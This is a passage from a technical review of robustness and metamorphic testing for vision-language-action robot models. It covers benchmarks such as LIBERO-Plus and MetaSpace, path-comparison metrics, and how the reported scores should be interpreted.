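| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |

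Averaged over all ten models, camera changes lowered the success rate by 62 percentage points and a new starting pose lowered it by 60. Rewording the instruction lowered it by 25, less than any other change except new textures. Some of the changes are far larger than VLATest's shifts of 5 centimetres and 5 degrees, though Fei and colleagues describe them as modest. The camera may end up twice as far away, or far around to one side of the table. A failure at those extremes is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody bumped the camera.

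### Taking the instruction away

Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for the small effect of rewording. The models might understand language well, they might rely on a few keywords, or they might ignore the instruction. The keyword explanation seemed unlikely because some rewordings had replaced the keywords, for example by calling a plate a "flat surface used for holding food".

In the first follow-up experiment, the models received an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite barely changed, and Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only on the Long suite, whose tasks take many steps. The unchanged result on Object is the fault, because a robot cannot determine what its user wants without an instruction.

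In the second experiment, the instruction named a different object in the same scene, and the success check changed to match. For instance, "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce". The success rate fell nearly to zero.

In nearly all the cases that Fei and colleagues examined, recordings showed the robot carrying out the original task. When told to put the butter in the basket, it put the alphabet soup there. These recordings are better evidence that the robot ignored the instruction than a low success rate would be. A robot might have tried to follow a request for tomato sauce but failed to grasp the bottle because it had not been trained on that movement in that scene. A tester who runs this kind of check should therefore record which object the robot went for as well as whether it succeeded.

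The likely cause is the training data. If each arrangement of objects always comes with the same instruction, the picture alone identifies the task and the network can ignore the instruction. In the Goal suite, however, all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. On the larger set of altered tasks that Fei and colleagues later published as a benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 99.0% of the reworded instructions in Object but only 53.2% in Goal. The model seems to use the instruction only when the scene does not identify the task, and then it performs badly with new wording. This makes the result for empty instructions somewhat puzzling, since a robot without an instruction should have done badly on Goal too.

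### Right object, wrong action

A newer model, π₀.₅, uses part of the instruction. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained it on a real robot arm with two objects at a time, each paired with one action. In one scenario, the robot learned to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back 5 centimetres. They then swapped the actions and asked it to rotate the banana.

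Each attempt could earn three points, one for choosing the right object, one for performing the right action and one for completing the task. Over four such scenarios, π₀.₅ scored 95.8% on the pairs it had practised and 38.2% on the swapped ones. In most of the swapped attempts, it went to the right object but ignored the verb in the instruction and repeated the action it had practised with that object. A robot that always did this would score 33%.

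The training made this shortcut easy, because there were only 16 demonstrations of each pair and the object always predicted the action. The experiment therefore shows how readily a model takes such a shortcut, but not how often π₀.₅ would do so after broader training. Even with so little data, a model could avoid the shortcut. w²VLA, which Tsagkas and colleagues designed to receive the object and the action as separate inputs, scored 91.7% on the swapped pairs.

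### A change relation for each invariance relation

All these experiments pair a change that should not matter with one that should.

| Input | Change that should not matter | Change that should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | replace the background | remove the object |
| Instruction | reword it | name another object or action |
| Objects on the table | add unrelated ones | move the target |

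Fei and colleagues split their layout changes as in the last row. For five of the ten models, the success rate fell little when unrelated objects appeared on the table, but much more when the target moved. They conclude that the models had memorised the target's usual position. This is plausible, but a moved object may also be harder to reach, so a recording of the gripper closing on the old position would be stronger evidence than a lower success rate.

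Testers should therefore pair an invariance relation with a change relation on the same input. A model that passes only the invariance relation is probably ignoring that input, while one that passes only the change relation uses the input but fails when it changes in ways that should not matter. OTTER, another model in the experiments by Tsagkas and colleagues, is close to the second case. Rewording cut its success on LIBERO tasks from 77.2% to 20.6%, yet on the real robot it usually went to the object named in the instruction. A tester who looked only at the rewording scores would rank OTTER far below OpenVLA-OFT for language, although OpenVLA-OFT often did not need the instruction.

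Besides naming another object, a tester can negate the instruction, as a later study of whole arm movements does.

### Blacked-out cameras

Changes in lighting lowered several models' success rates by only about 10 points, so Fei and colleagues checked whether these models were using their cameras. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every image. When they blacked out only the view over the table, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts, relying on the wrist camera.

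Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera also explains the small effect of lighting, because changes in lighting alter its close-up view less. The other results are consistent with this explanation. Under changed lighting, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.8% of attempts with a wrist camera and 68.2% without one. The success rates of OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, fell by 50 to 72 percentage points.

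A model can reasonably rely on a second camera, since both cameras can show the robot where an object is. When several objects are within reach, though, only the instruction identifies the right one. The result still affects how we should read the scores for camera changes, because LIBERO-Plus moves only the camera over the table. A model that can do half of its tasks without that camera may have earned part of its score by ignoring the moved view. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% under camera changes with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. A tester could check whether a model can handle a new viewpoint by blacking out the wrist camera during the test, though the model would first have to manage the unchanged scenes that way.

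### Two changes at once

A home robot may face a moved camera and a new tablecloth at the same time. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT on every pair of six changes, with 2,000 trials per pair. They left out reworded instructions because they considered those scores misleading.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, s₁₁ the rate with both, and T the sum of all four. If the tester runs the four conditions equally often, s₁₁/T is the share of all successes that occurred with both changes present. Fei and colleagues compare this with the share they would expect if the changes were independent:

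Δ = s₁₁/T − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/T] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/T]

This simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / T²

The gap Δ is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. It is negative if the two together remove more successes than they would in that case.

For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75% of trials with new textures and 57.30% with a moved camera. If we take its 97.1% on unchanged tasks as s₀₀, independent changes would leave 0.8575 × 0.573 / 0.971, or 50.6%. The actual rate with both changes was 37.7%, which makes Δ about −0.016. The shortfall of 13 percentage points is easier to interpret than Δ. New textures reduce the success rate much more when the camera has also moved than when they are the only change.

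The same calculation gives a shortfall of 3 to 13 points for all 15 pairs, and Fei and colleagues found the interaction statistically significant in 12 of them. Differences in difficulty between tasks would normally produce a surplus instead, because the model tends to succeed at the easiest tasks under both changes. The effect is therefore probably real for this model, and scores from single changes would overestimate how well it handles several at once. Whether newer models behave the same way is an open question.

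### Scores in late 2026

The published benchmark contains 10,030 altered tasks. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 and removed those that all or most of their models solved, so the scores differ slightly from those in the first robot table. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 69.6% of the published tasks.

Scores on this benchmark are comparable only if we know whether a model trained on changed scenes. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings from altered scenes. Three groups trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations:

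- Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DIVA*, added a module to OpenVLA-OFT that weakens the parts of the image that seem irrelevant to the instruction.
- Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, had their model, MCF-Proto, work out each movement in a local frame of reference that it predicts from what it sees, instead of along fixed axes.
- Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, published in October, tested the model ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B as the part that processes images and text.

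| Model | Trained on changed scenes | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | no | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 69.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with DIVA | no | 62.4% | 33.7% | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| MCF-Proto | no | 69.7% | 66.0% | 80.1% | not given |
| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B | no | 65.7% | 60.8% | 83.9% | 80.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | yes | 92.8% | 30.3% | 85.8% | 79.5% |

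The last two models have almost the same total but very different weaknesses. The retrained model handles camera changes well because its training data included camera angles only 5 degrees from those in the test. The data included no changed starting poses, and the model still fails about 70% of tasks when the starting pose changes. Its 92.8% on camera changes therefore measures how well it learned a familiar kind of change. ABot-M0 was not trained on such changes, so its 65.7% is better evidence of how a model performs with a camera position that its developers did not anticipate. On the standard tasks, ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of attempts.

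Ma and colleagues intended to run each altered task once, but their records contain duplicates for 101 tasks. The results conflicted for only three of these. This suggests that chance had little effect on ABot-M0's total, although the duplicates were not a planned test of repeatability.

The wording scores are all close to 80% or above, but they have the same limitation as the 2025 scores because the benchmark rewords instructions without asking for a different object. Ma and colleagues caution that their results do not demonstrate understanding of all language variations.

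*ΔWAM* (2026) lists a higher total, 85.7% for π₀.₅, with 75.4% on camera changes, but its comparison table does not separate models by training data. The same table includes π₀ twice, once with the original total of 53.6% and once with 69.4% from a rerun. On camera changes alone, the two entries are 13.8% and 61.0%. Because two runs of nominally the same model can differ this much, a lead of a few points between papers is weak evidence that one model is better.

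*ΔWAM* also reports a total of 87.8% for its own model, which would be the highest in the table. But the average of the model's scores for the seven kinds of change, weighted by the number of tasks in each, is only about 82.8%, which would put it behind π₀.₅.

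## Comparing whole movements of a robot arm, 2026

In a study presented in May 2026 at ICST, a software testing conference, Valle and colleagues compared the gripper's whole path in the source test with its path in the follow-up test. VLATest and LIBERO-Plus checked only whether the robot completed its task. Valle and colleagues also ran this success check on every follow-up, which shows how often the two kinds of test agree.

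### The Fréchet distance

The *Fréchet distance* compares the routes of two arm movements without penalising differences in speed. A second-by-second comparison would penalise an arm that took the same route as another but paused halfway, because it would be in a different place from the first arm at every later moment. If a person and a dog each walk along their own path, and can slow down or stop but not turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

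A recorded path is a list of points, so in practice a program computes the discrete version, which *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, also uses:

d_F = the minimum, over all ordered pairings, of the largest distance between paired points

An ordered pairing of the points in two movements matches first point with first and last with last, includes every point and never goes backwards. In an invented example, a gripper moves straight to a can 30 centimetres away in the source test but swings out to one side in the follow-up test.

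| Source path (cm) | Follow-up path (cm) | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 5) | 5 |
| (20, 0) | (20, 15) | 15 |
| (30, 0) | (30, 0) | 0 |

The largest distance in this pairing is 15 centimetres. No other pairing has a smaller largest distance, because (20, 15) has to pair with some point of the source path and the nearest one is 15 centimetres away. The Fréchet distance is therefore 15 centimetres. If the arm pauses at (10, 5), the recording repeats that point, but every copy can pair with (10, 0), so the Fréchet distance stays the same.

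The measure counts only the largest gap, so an arm that stayed 9 centimetres to the side of the source path throughout would get a lower distance than this one, which left that path only briefly. The measure also ignores speed, small tremors, and whether the gripper is open or closed.

### Five relations on the path

Let τ(P, E) be the path the gripper follows when the robot receives instruction P in environment E. The subscripts s and f mark the source and follow-up tests, and δ is the tolerance.

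| Change | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Pick the apple" becomes "Grab the apple" | d_F(τ(Pₛ, E), τ(P_f, E)) ≤ δ |
| Extra object | more objects on the table, away from the target | d_F(τ(P, Eₛ), τ(P, E_f)) ≤ δ |
| Brightness | a slightly brighter or darker scene | d_F(τ(P, Eₛ), τ(P, E_f)) ≤ δ |
| Negation | "Pick the apple" becomes "Don't pick the apple" | d_F(τ(Pₛ, E), τ(P_f, E)) ≥ δ |
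| Moved target | the apple shifts by Δp | α‖Δp‖ ≤ d_F(τ(P, Eₛ), τ(P, E_f)) ≤ β‖Δp‖ |

The first three are invariance relations and the last two are change relations. The paper gives no values for α and β. If a tester set α to 0.5 and β to 2 and moved the apple by 10 centimetres, the two paths would have to differ by 5 to 20 centimetres.

Valle and colleagues placed the extra objects 10 centimetres from the target, but an object at that distance can still stand between the target and the gripper. An arm that steers around it violates the relation even though its behaviour is sensible. The tester already has the source path, so a safer rule would be to keep each new object at least a set distance from every point on that path.

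The negation relation can also misjudge a robot. If the arm obeys "Don't pick the apple" by staying still, its path is a single point, and the Fréchet distance is the distance from that point to the farthest point on the source path. If the gripper starts 15 centimetres above the apple and the source path never goes farther than that from the start, the distance is 15 centimetres. With a required minimum of 20, the test would report a violation even though the arm obeyed. An arm that picked up the apple by a sufficiently different route would pass. Checking directly that the apple stays on the table would avoid both mistakes and wouldn't need a source test.

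Synonyms are only valid follow-ups if they preserve the task. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, had one language model reword instructions and a second confirm that the meaning was the same. One of the researchers then judged that 78 of the 240 rewordings (32%) changed the task. Valle and colleagues mostly make smaller edits, so their share of invalid follow-ups is probably lower. Sensitivity to wording is also a real weakness in at least one of the models they tested. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a single rewording cut OpenVLA's success rate on one set of tasks from 85.6% to 47.6%, and rewording still lowered success when they counted only the rewordings judged equivalent.

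### From 1,864 successes to 9,320 pairs

The experiment used SimplerEnv, a simulator with two robot arms. The Google Robot picked up objects and moved one near another, and the WidowX put one object on or into another. Valle and colleagues kept only source tests that passed the success check, which left 728 for EO-1, 406 for SpatialVLA, 386 for π₀, 228 for GR00T-N1.5 and 116 for OpenVLA. Each of these 1,864 tests produced one follow-up for each relation, or 9,320 in total. Because EO-1 contributed 39% of the tests and OpenVLA only 6%, the overall figures mostly reflect the stronger models.

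In 4,295 of the follow-ups (46%), the robot failed the success check, although it had passed in every source test. As in VLATest, the robot may have passed some source tests by luck, and the paper reports no reruns of unchanged scenes to measure this. The effect of luck probably differs between models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, repeated unchanged runs of four models. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT produced exactly the same path each time, but UniVLA and π₀.₅, which generate their movements partly at random, did not. However, Li and colleagues found that two runs of OpenVLA-OFT from the same 500 starting positions ended differently in 4% of cases, which they attributed to rounding errors on a busy processor.

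### Tolerances taken from the results

Valle and colleagues chose tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres to lie near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances between paths in a preliminary analysis. The first four rows of the table divide up the 9,320 follow-ups, and the last three are calculated from those four.

| | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the success check only | 640 | 1,776 | 2,877 |
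| Violated the relation only | 3,527 | 1,991 | 882 |
| Both | 3,655 | 2,519 | 1,418 |
| Neither | 1,498 | 3,034 | 4,143 |
| Violation rate | 77% | 48% | 25% |
| Failed tasks among violations | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| Failed tasks among satisfied relations | 30% | 37% | 41% |

(The paper prints 882 as 8882, but its total of 5,177 for that tolerance confirms the smaller number.)

The 3,527 violations that the success check missed at 0.1 metres are weaker evidence for metamorphic testing than they seem, because the number largely reflects the choice of tolerance. If a tester sets the tolerance at the median distance, about half of the pairs will exceed it, however good or bad the robots are. The percentiles alone would produce violation rates of about 80%, 50% and 20%, close to the actual 77%, 48% and 25%. At 0.1 metres, the relations flagged 70% of the runs that passed the success check.

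Much of the overlap could also be due to chance. Since 46% of all follow-ups failed the success check, 4,510 follow-ups chosen at random would include about 2,080 failures. The 4,510 violations at 0.2 metres included 2,519. Violations therefore do help predict failure, but less than the size of the overlap suggests.

The last two rows of the table are more informative because they compare violations with satisfied relations. At 0.2 metres, the robot failed its task in 56% of the pairs that violated a relation and in 37% of those that satisfied one, so a violation is a moderate warning sign. The gap between the two rows is 21 percentage points at 0.1 metres, 19 at 0.2 and 21 at 0.3. By this measure no tolerance stands out, although Valle and colleagues conclude that the medium one offers the best trade-off. The choice depends more on how many videos a tester has time to watch.

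The violation rate would be more meaningful if the tolerance were based on acceptable variation. The tester could run each source test several times without changes, measure the distances between successful runs, and set the tolerance just above most of them. Half of the pairs would then exceed the tolerance only if the changes affected the robot more than the usual variation between unchanged runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* similarly takes its scale from the distances among expert demonstrations.

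### Obeying "don't" may count as a failure

A robot that obeys "Don't pick the apple" will fail the usual success check unless the tester reverses the check. The paper states that the success checks also ran on all follow-ups, but doesn't explain how the negated instructions were handled.

One case on the project page suggests that the success check was not reversed for instructions telling the robot not to act. Valle and colleagues list it among the cases in which the robot passed the check in both runs but violated a relation. The follow-up instruction was "Cease the act of picking blue plastic bottle". If the check had been reversed, the robot could have passed only by leaving the bottle alone, and its path would then normally have changed enough to satisfy the relation. It seems more likely that the robot picked up the bottle and the unreversed check counted this as a success. This evidence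 is weak, though, because the same list includes a case labelled "Reachability Failure", in which a can was moved by 10 centimetres, and a robot that could not reach the can should not have passed either.

Leaving the check unreversed would affect the table. Suppose a robot obeys 40 of 100 negated instructions and carries out the original task in the other 60. The 40 obedient runs would satisfy the relation but fail the check, and the other 60 would violate the relation but pass the check. All 100 would fall into the two "only" rows and look like faults that one method had missed. Negated instructions make up a fifth of the follow-ups, so this could inflate both rows considerably. It would also make the link between violations and failed tasks look weaker than it is for the other four relations.

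It is also unclear how Valle and colleagues ordered the three values of the tolerance δ for the negation relation, which becomes stricter as δ increases. They report that violation rates fell for every relation as the tests became less strict, so they may have reversed the order for negation, but they do not say so.

### Which changes caused violations, and what went wrong

The tolerances largely determine the overall violation rate, but they are the same for all models, so comparing the invariance relations is still useful. Extra objects caused the most violations in nearly every combination of model and task at a tolerance of 0.1 metres, and in 14 of the 20 combinations at 0.3 metres. Negation also had high rates, which fits the evidence from LIBERO-Plus that models can ignore their instructions. Synonyms and changes in brightness caused fewer violations at the medium tolerance. The high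 rate for extra objects probably includes more false alarms than the rates for synonyms and brightness, because some of the added objects may have stood in the arm's way.

Two experts watched videos of 192 cases to find out what the alarms meant, and described in their own words why the robot had failed. Half of the cases had failed a success check and half had violated a relation. One of the researchers sorted the descriptions into types, and another refined the result with suggestions from three language models. They arrived at three broad groups: manipulation, motion, and planning and reasoning.

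Cases that only the success check caught were mostly planning failures, such as stopping before finishing or doing the steps in the wrong order. The relations more often exposed detours, unsteady or jerky movement, and collisions with objects. They also revealed robots that did not adjust their path properly when the target moved. Valle and colleagues conclude that the success check captures the outcome of a task and the relations capture how the robot behaves during it.

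The descriptions support the claim that the relations can find faults of a different kind, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. The experts had to explain why the robot failed, so every violation was treated as a failure, and the study gives no false-alarm rate. Each expert spent about an hour and a half on the whole set, or 28 seconds per case, and every case had two videos. The researchers picked cases to cover as many models, relations and tasks as possible, which is a good way to discover different types of failure but makes the sample unrepresentative of all violations.

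### Is a different path a worse path?

At 0.2 metres, the robot passed the success check in 1,991 of the 4,510 pairs that violated a relation. In some of these, it will have done the job badly. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that dropped an object next to a cabinet and then pushed it inside when they closed the door. These runs passed the success check because the object was in the cabinet. But a robot can also reach a can from the left in one run and from the right in the next, and both routes may be equally good.

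Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence on how path differences relate to success. They gave pairs of models the same task in the same scene and compared the two paths with *dynamic time warping*. Like the Fréchet distance, this method matches points in order, but it minimises the sum of the distances instead of the largest one. They then divided the sum by the number of points in both paths. In the can example, that gives (0 + 5 + 15 + 0) / 8 = 2.5 centimetres, compared with a Fréchet distance of 15 centimetres, so their figures are not comparable with the tolerances above.

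The median distance was 1.2 centimetres when both models succeeded and 3.8 when only one did. For all ten tasks and all six pairs of models, the median was lower when both succeeded. When both succeeded, 90% of the distances lay between 0.8 and 2.1 centimetres, and when only one did, between 1.7 and 8.2. These ranges overlap, so a distance of 1.9 centimetres could come from either group.

Failed runs also last longer, which explains part of the difference. Successful runs ended after a median of 102 movements, while every failed run continued to the limit of 240, which gave the arm more time to wander. When Lin and colleagues compared only the first 72 movements, the gap between the medians shrank to about 39% of its original size. The same effect may explain some of the link between violations and failed tasks in the study by Valle and colleagues.

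Lin and colleagues caution that similar paths do not imply equally good execution, because position leaves out force, contact and the angle of the gripper. To judge quality, a tester needs measures on which more is worse. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, used several of these on LIBERO-Plus. One is *jerk*, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. If xₜ is the gripper's position at step t and Δt the time between steps, the jerk at that step is

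‖xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ / (Δt)³

Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is zero when a gripper moves in a straight line at constant speed. High jerk strains the arm and wears it out faster. Higham and colleagues measured jerk, how long a run took, how far the gripper travelled and how much it opened and closed. They counted only successful runs, so a test that checks only for success would miss any deterioration they found.

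The table shows what happened to two models on the Spatial suite when the camera moved. The changes are medians over ten tasks.

| | π₀.₅ | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the moved camera | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Average jerk | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Gripper opening and closing | +37.8% | +2.5% |
| Path length | +6.1% | −3.0% |

The two models look equally robust by success rate, but π₀.₅ became much slower and jerkier. In one of its successful runs, it dropped a bowl and picked it up again. The Fréchet distance could miss much of this change in movement, because pauses do not affect it and small tremors barely do. It would reflect the dropped bowl only if the arm strayed far enough from its usual path.

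Changes to the objects on the table lengthened successful runs by a median of at most 5.3% in any model and suite, and raised average jerk by at most 5.5%. Valle and colleagues, however, found that extra objects were the most frequent cause of violations. The two studies used different simulators and mostly different models, and LIBERO-Plus sometimes moves the target as well as adding objects. Still, the comparison suggests that many of those violations were paths that were different but not much worse.

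Higham and colleagues point out that if a change makes a clumsy robot fail outright, its clumsy runs disappear from the sample of successful runs, and the remaining ones may look better than before. Testers therefore need to report the success rate alongside these measures. They could also turn the measures into one-sided metamorphic relations, for instance by requiring that moving the camera increase the duration by no more than 10%. A violation would mean that the follow-up run was worse, which a large Fréchet distance does not.

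### VISOR: a model that watches the video

People can often see from a video that a robot has done a poor job, but watching thousands of videos takes too long. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a *vision-language model*, which answers written questions about images. The model receives frames from one run and the robot's instruction, and decides whether the robot succeeded. With a second prompt, it grades the quality as high, medium or low. This method needs neither a source test nor a success check written for the task.

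Saurabh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 simulated runs of the same four tasks. Half of the runs were successful. In an earlier small trial, they also tested four open-source models, which labelled every video a success. The table shows the share of successful and failed runs that each model judged correctly. The figures for failed runs are calculated from the published precision and recall.

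| Task | GPT-4.1, successes | GPT-4.1, failures | Gemini, successes | Gemini, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 25% | 95% | 73% | 43% |
| Pick up | 54% | 84% | 84% | 46% |
| Put into | 74% | 98% | 65% | 82% |
| Put on | 75% | 97% | 87% | 58% |

GPT-4.1 caught nearly all failures but rejected three quarters of the successful "move near" runs. Gemini missed more than half of the failures in two tasks. It sometimes accepted runs in which the arm almost placed the object, or in which the arm put a Coca-Cola can in the basket when the instruction named Pepsi.

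The relations at 0.2 metres raised an alarm in 59% of failed tasks and raised none in 60% of successful ones. GPT-4.1 was clearly better at telling success from failure in every task except "move near", although it judged a different set of runs. This is unsurprising because the relations measure changes in movement and were not meant to replace a success check.

The quality grades matter more here because they cover what a success check leaves out. Saurabh and colleagues compared them with human grades of the same videos. Depending on the task, GPT-4.1 gave the right grade in 19% to 48% of cases and Gemini in 21% to 30%. The models often missed hesitation, vibration, unstable grasps and slight collisions, and tended to grade a run by how it ended. A comparison of movements should catch largely these faults, so VISOR cannot yet replace one. But both models date from 2025, and newer ones may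 detect more of them.

The models' confidence did not help identify wrong answers. When judging success, both gave their chosen answer an average probability of about 98% or higher in every task, even where many of the answers were wrong. A tester therefore cannot accept the high-confidence answers and check only the rest by hand.

Each verdict cost about 3 cents and took 7 seconds. Judging all 9,320 follow-ups from the path study would cost roughly $280 and take 18 hours, or less if several videos were judged in parallel. Computing a Fréchet distance takes almost no time or money once both runs exist, so a tester could use it to choose which videos to send to a model or a person.

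*MANGO* instead keeps the success check but applies it to each step. Language models break an instruction such as "store the bottle of water in the fridge" into opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, putting it inside and closing the door, then write a check for each step using the simulator's own functions. On two benchmarks, these checks detected about as many failures as the usual ones and also showed which step had gone wrong, which a violated relation on the path does not show. They still accept a slow or jerky movement if it completes the step.

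## Checking an embodied agent's spatial answers against each other: MetaSpace, 2026

Success checks can miss an agent's misunderstanding of its surroundings, just as they can miss clumsy movement. An *embodied agent* is a program that acts through a real or simulated body. In the agents tested here, a vision-language model chooses each action from camera images. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent 1.7 metres tall that judges a 2-metre doorway to be 1.8 metres high. The agent still gets through and completes the task, despite the 20-centimetre error. An agent 1.9 metres tall that made the same error would turn back, even though it could fit through.

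An agent may turn the wrong way several times and still reach its destination. MetaSpace therefore checks whether the agent's answers about direction, distance, size and depth agree with each other, regardless of the task's outcome.

### From a recorded route to logical facts

The pictures come from 158 recorded routes in simulators: 60 of a household robot, 48 of a robot arm at a table and 50 of a drone outdoors. An object detector finds the objects, tracks them across pictures and marks them, so that the model doesn't fail merely because it missed one. MetaSpace then selects moments from a route and asks related questions about them. The source test and the follow-up test use the same pictures but different questions.

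The model has to answer in a fixed format. MetaSpace turns each answer into a fact in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and compares the facts using six relations:

| Relation | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | if A is east of B and B is east of C, A is east of C |
| Symmetry | if A is east of B, B is west of A, and the distance is the same both ways |
| Contradiction | the agent cannot accept both "east" and "west" for the same pair |
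| Triangle inequality | the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the way through B |
| Size and depth | an object looks half as tall from twice as far away |
| Size ratio | if a table is twice as tall as a stool in one picture, it is in the next |

As in a single-frame test, all six models answered questions about the same recordings, so their scores do not measure how often a misjudgement would make an agent fail.

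### Transitivity, worked through

Suppose the agent answers that the lamp is east of the chair and the chair is east of the door. The Prolog rule is

```
eastOf(X, Z) :- eastOf(X, Y), eastOf(Y, Z).
```

which means that X is east of Z if X is east of some Y and Y is east of Z. Prolog puts in the lamp, the chair and the door and concludes that the lamp is east of the door. If the agent answers "west" when asked about the lamp and the door directly, it violates the relation.

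This conclusion holds even if "east" covers a range of directions. If it means anything within 22.5 degrees of due east, two moves in that range always add up to a move in the same range. Combining different directions is riskier. Xu and colleagues add east and north to get northeast, but if the lamp is 1 metre east of the door and the table is 5 metres north of the lamp, the table is only 11 degrees off due north as seen from the door. An agent that answers "north" would be correct but would still violate the relation.

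### Size and depth, worked through

In a simple camera, an object's height in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance. A chair that is 200 pixels tall at 2 metres is 100 pixels tall at 4 metres. The relation is

|S₁/S₂ − D₂/D₁| < ε

where S₁ and S₂ are the chair's heights in the two pictures, D₁ and D₂ are the distances that the model estimates, and the tolerance ε is 0.1. For this chair S₁/S₂ is 2. Three invented pairs of answers give:

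| Estimated distances | D₂/D₁ | Difference | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m and 4 m | 2.0 | 0 | satisfied |
| 2 m and 3 m | 1.5 | 0.5 | violated |
| 3 m and 6 m | 2.0 | 0 | satisfied, though both are 50% too far |

Xu and colleagues describe the tolerance as a relative error of 10%, but their formula uses the plain difference between the expected and estimated ratios. Suppose the expected ratio is 2 and the agent estimates distances of 2 and 3.7 metres. The estimated ratio is 1.85, which is only 7.5% too low, but it violates the formula because the difference of 0.15 exceeds 0.1. If the tester swaps the two pictures, the expected ratio becomes 0.5 and the estimated ratio 0.54, so the same answers pass. Dividing the difference by the expected ratio would largely remove this dependence on order.

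### What a contradiction leaves open

As in other metamorphic tests, a violation does not show which answer is wrong. In the lamp example, it could be any of the three.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) narrows this down by giving a model its own earlier answer as text and asking again. The test uses objects built from coloured blocks. A version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to count the blocks of each colour identified the most common colours in only 35.0% of cases from the pictures, but in 74.2% when given its own counts as text. When those counts were exactly right, it succeeded in 99.4% of cases, compared with 40.8% from pictures of the same objects. The model could identify the most common colours from the counts, but often did not when it had only the pictures.

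More seriously, these checks miss consistent mistakes. An agent that always swaps east and west still satisfies transitivity and symmetry, and one that doubles every distance still satisfies the triangle inequality, even though their answers don't match the room in the pictures.

Xu and colleagues estimated how often this happens by running MetaSpace and five existing benchmarks on a separate set of routes. Five reviewers judged that 1,080 of the errors found by at least one method could matter for a task. MetaSpace found 988 of these and missed the other 92, or 8.5%, because the answers were consistent but wrong. The true share is probably higher, since the count leaves out errors that every method missed. EmbodiedBench, which looks mainly at whether the agent completes its task, found only 35 of the 1,080.

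All the routes came from simulators, so a tester with access to the objects' recorded positions could also check many of the answers directly. The relations would be more useful for pictures from a real robot, because somebody would have to measure the room before checking those answers directly.

### Scores for six models from 2024 and 2025

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen-VL, InternVL3.5-8B and DeepSeek-VL2-small. All six came out between May 2024 and August 2025, so the newest are more than a year old, and several generations of models have followed.

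MetaSpace tested each model on the same 30,300 test cases. Together the models failed 90,422 checks, about half of the total, with individual failure rates ranging from 43% to 54%. A single misjudgement can account for several of these failures, because if an agent misplaces one chair, every comparison that involves the chair may fail.

A skill's score is the share of its checks that the agent passed. GPT-5 had the highest average over eight skills, 0.52, and the lowest average was 0.44. Five people scored 0.96 on a tenth of the test cases. Part of their lead on depth and size comes from the tolerances, which Xu and colleagues set so that about 90% of human estimates would pass. But the gap stayed large when they varied the depth tolerance by up to 50% in either direction, with GPT-4o scoring between 0.39 and 0.48 and people between 0.88 and 0.97.

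### Are directions harder than distances?

Every model scored below 0.38 on each skill that involved directions, while most scores for distance, size and depth were above 0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that models trained on picture descriptions learn about objects and quantities but get little practice in three-dimensional reasoning.

The relations themselves may explain part of the difference, because distances are easier to keep consistent without looking. An agent that answers "two steps" to every distance question always satisfies symmetry, but one that gives the same direction every time, such as "east", always violates it.

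The same applies to size, where five of the six models scored above 0.7. A model that always gives a chair and a table their usual heights satisfies the size-ratio relation whatever the pictures show. Xu and colleagues attribute the high scores to knowledge of typical dimensions. *From Indoor to Open World* (2025) found that models rely heavily on such knowledge and that their estimates become much less accurate when a picture contradicts it. A tester could add a change relation by resizing one object in the simulator and requiring the estimated ratio to change accordingly.

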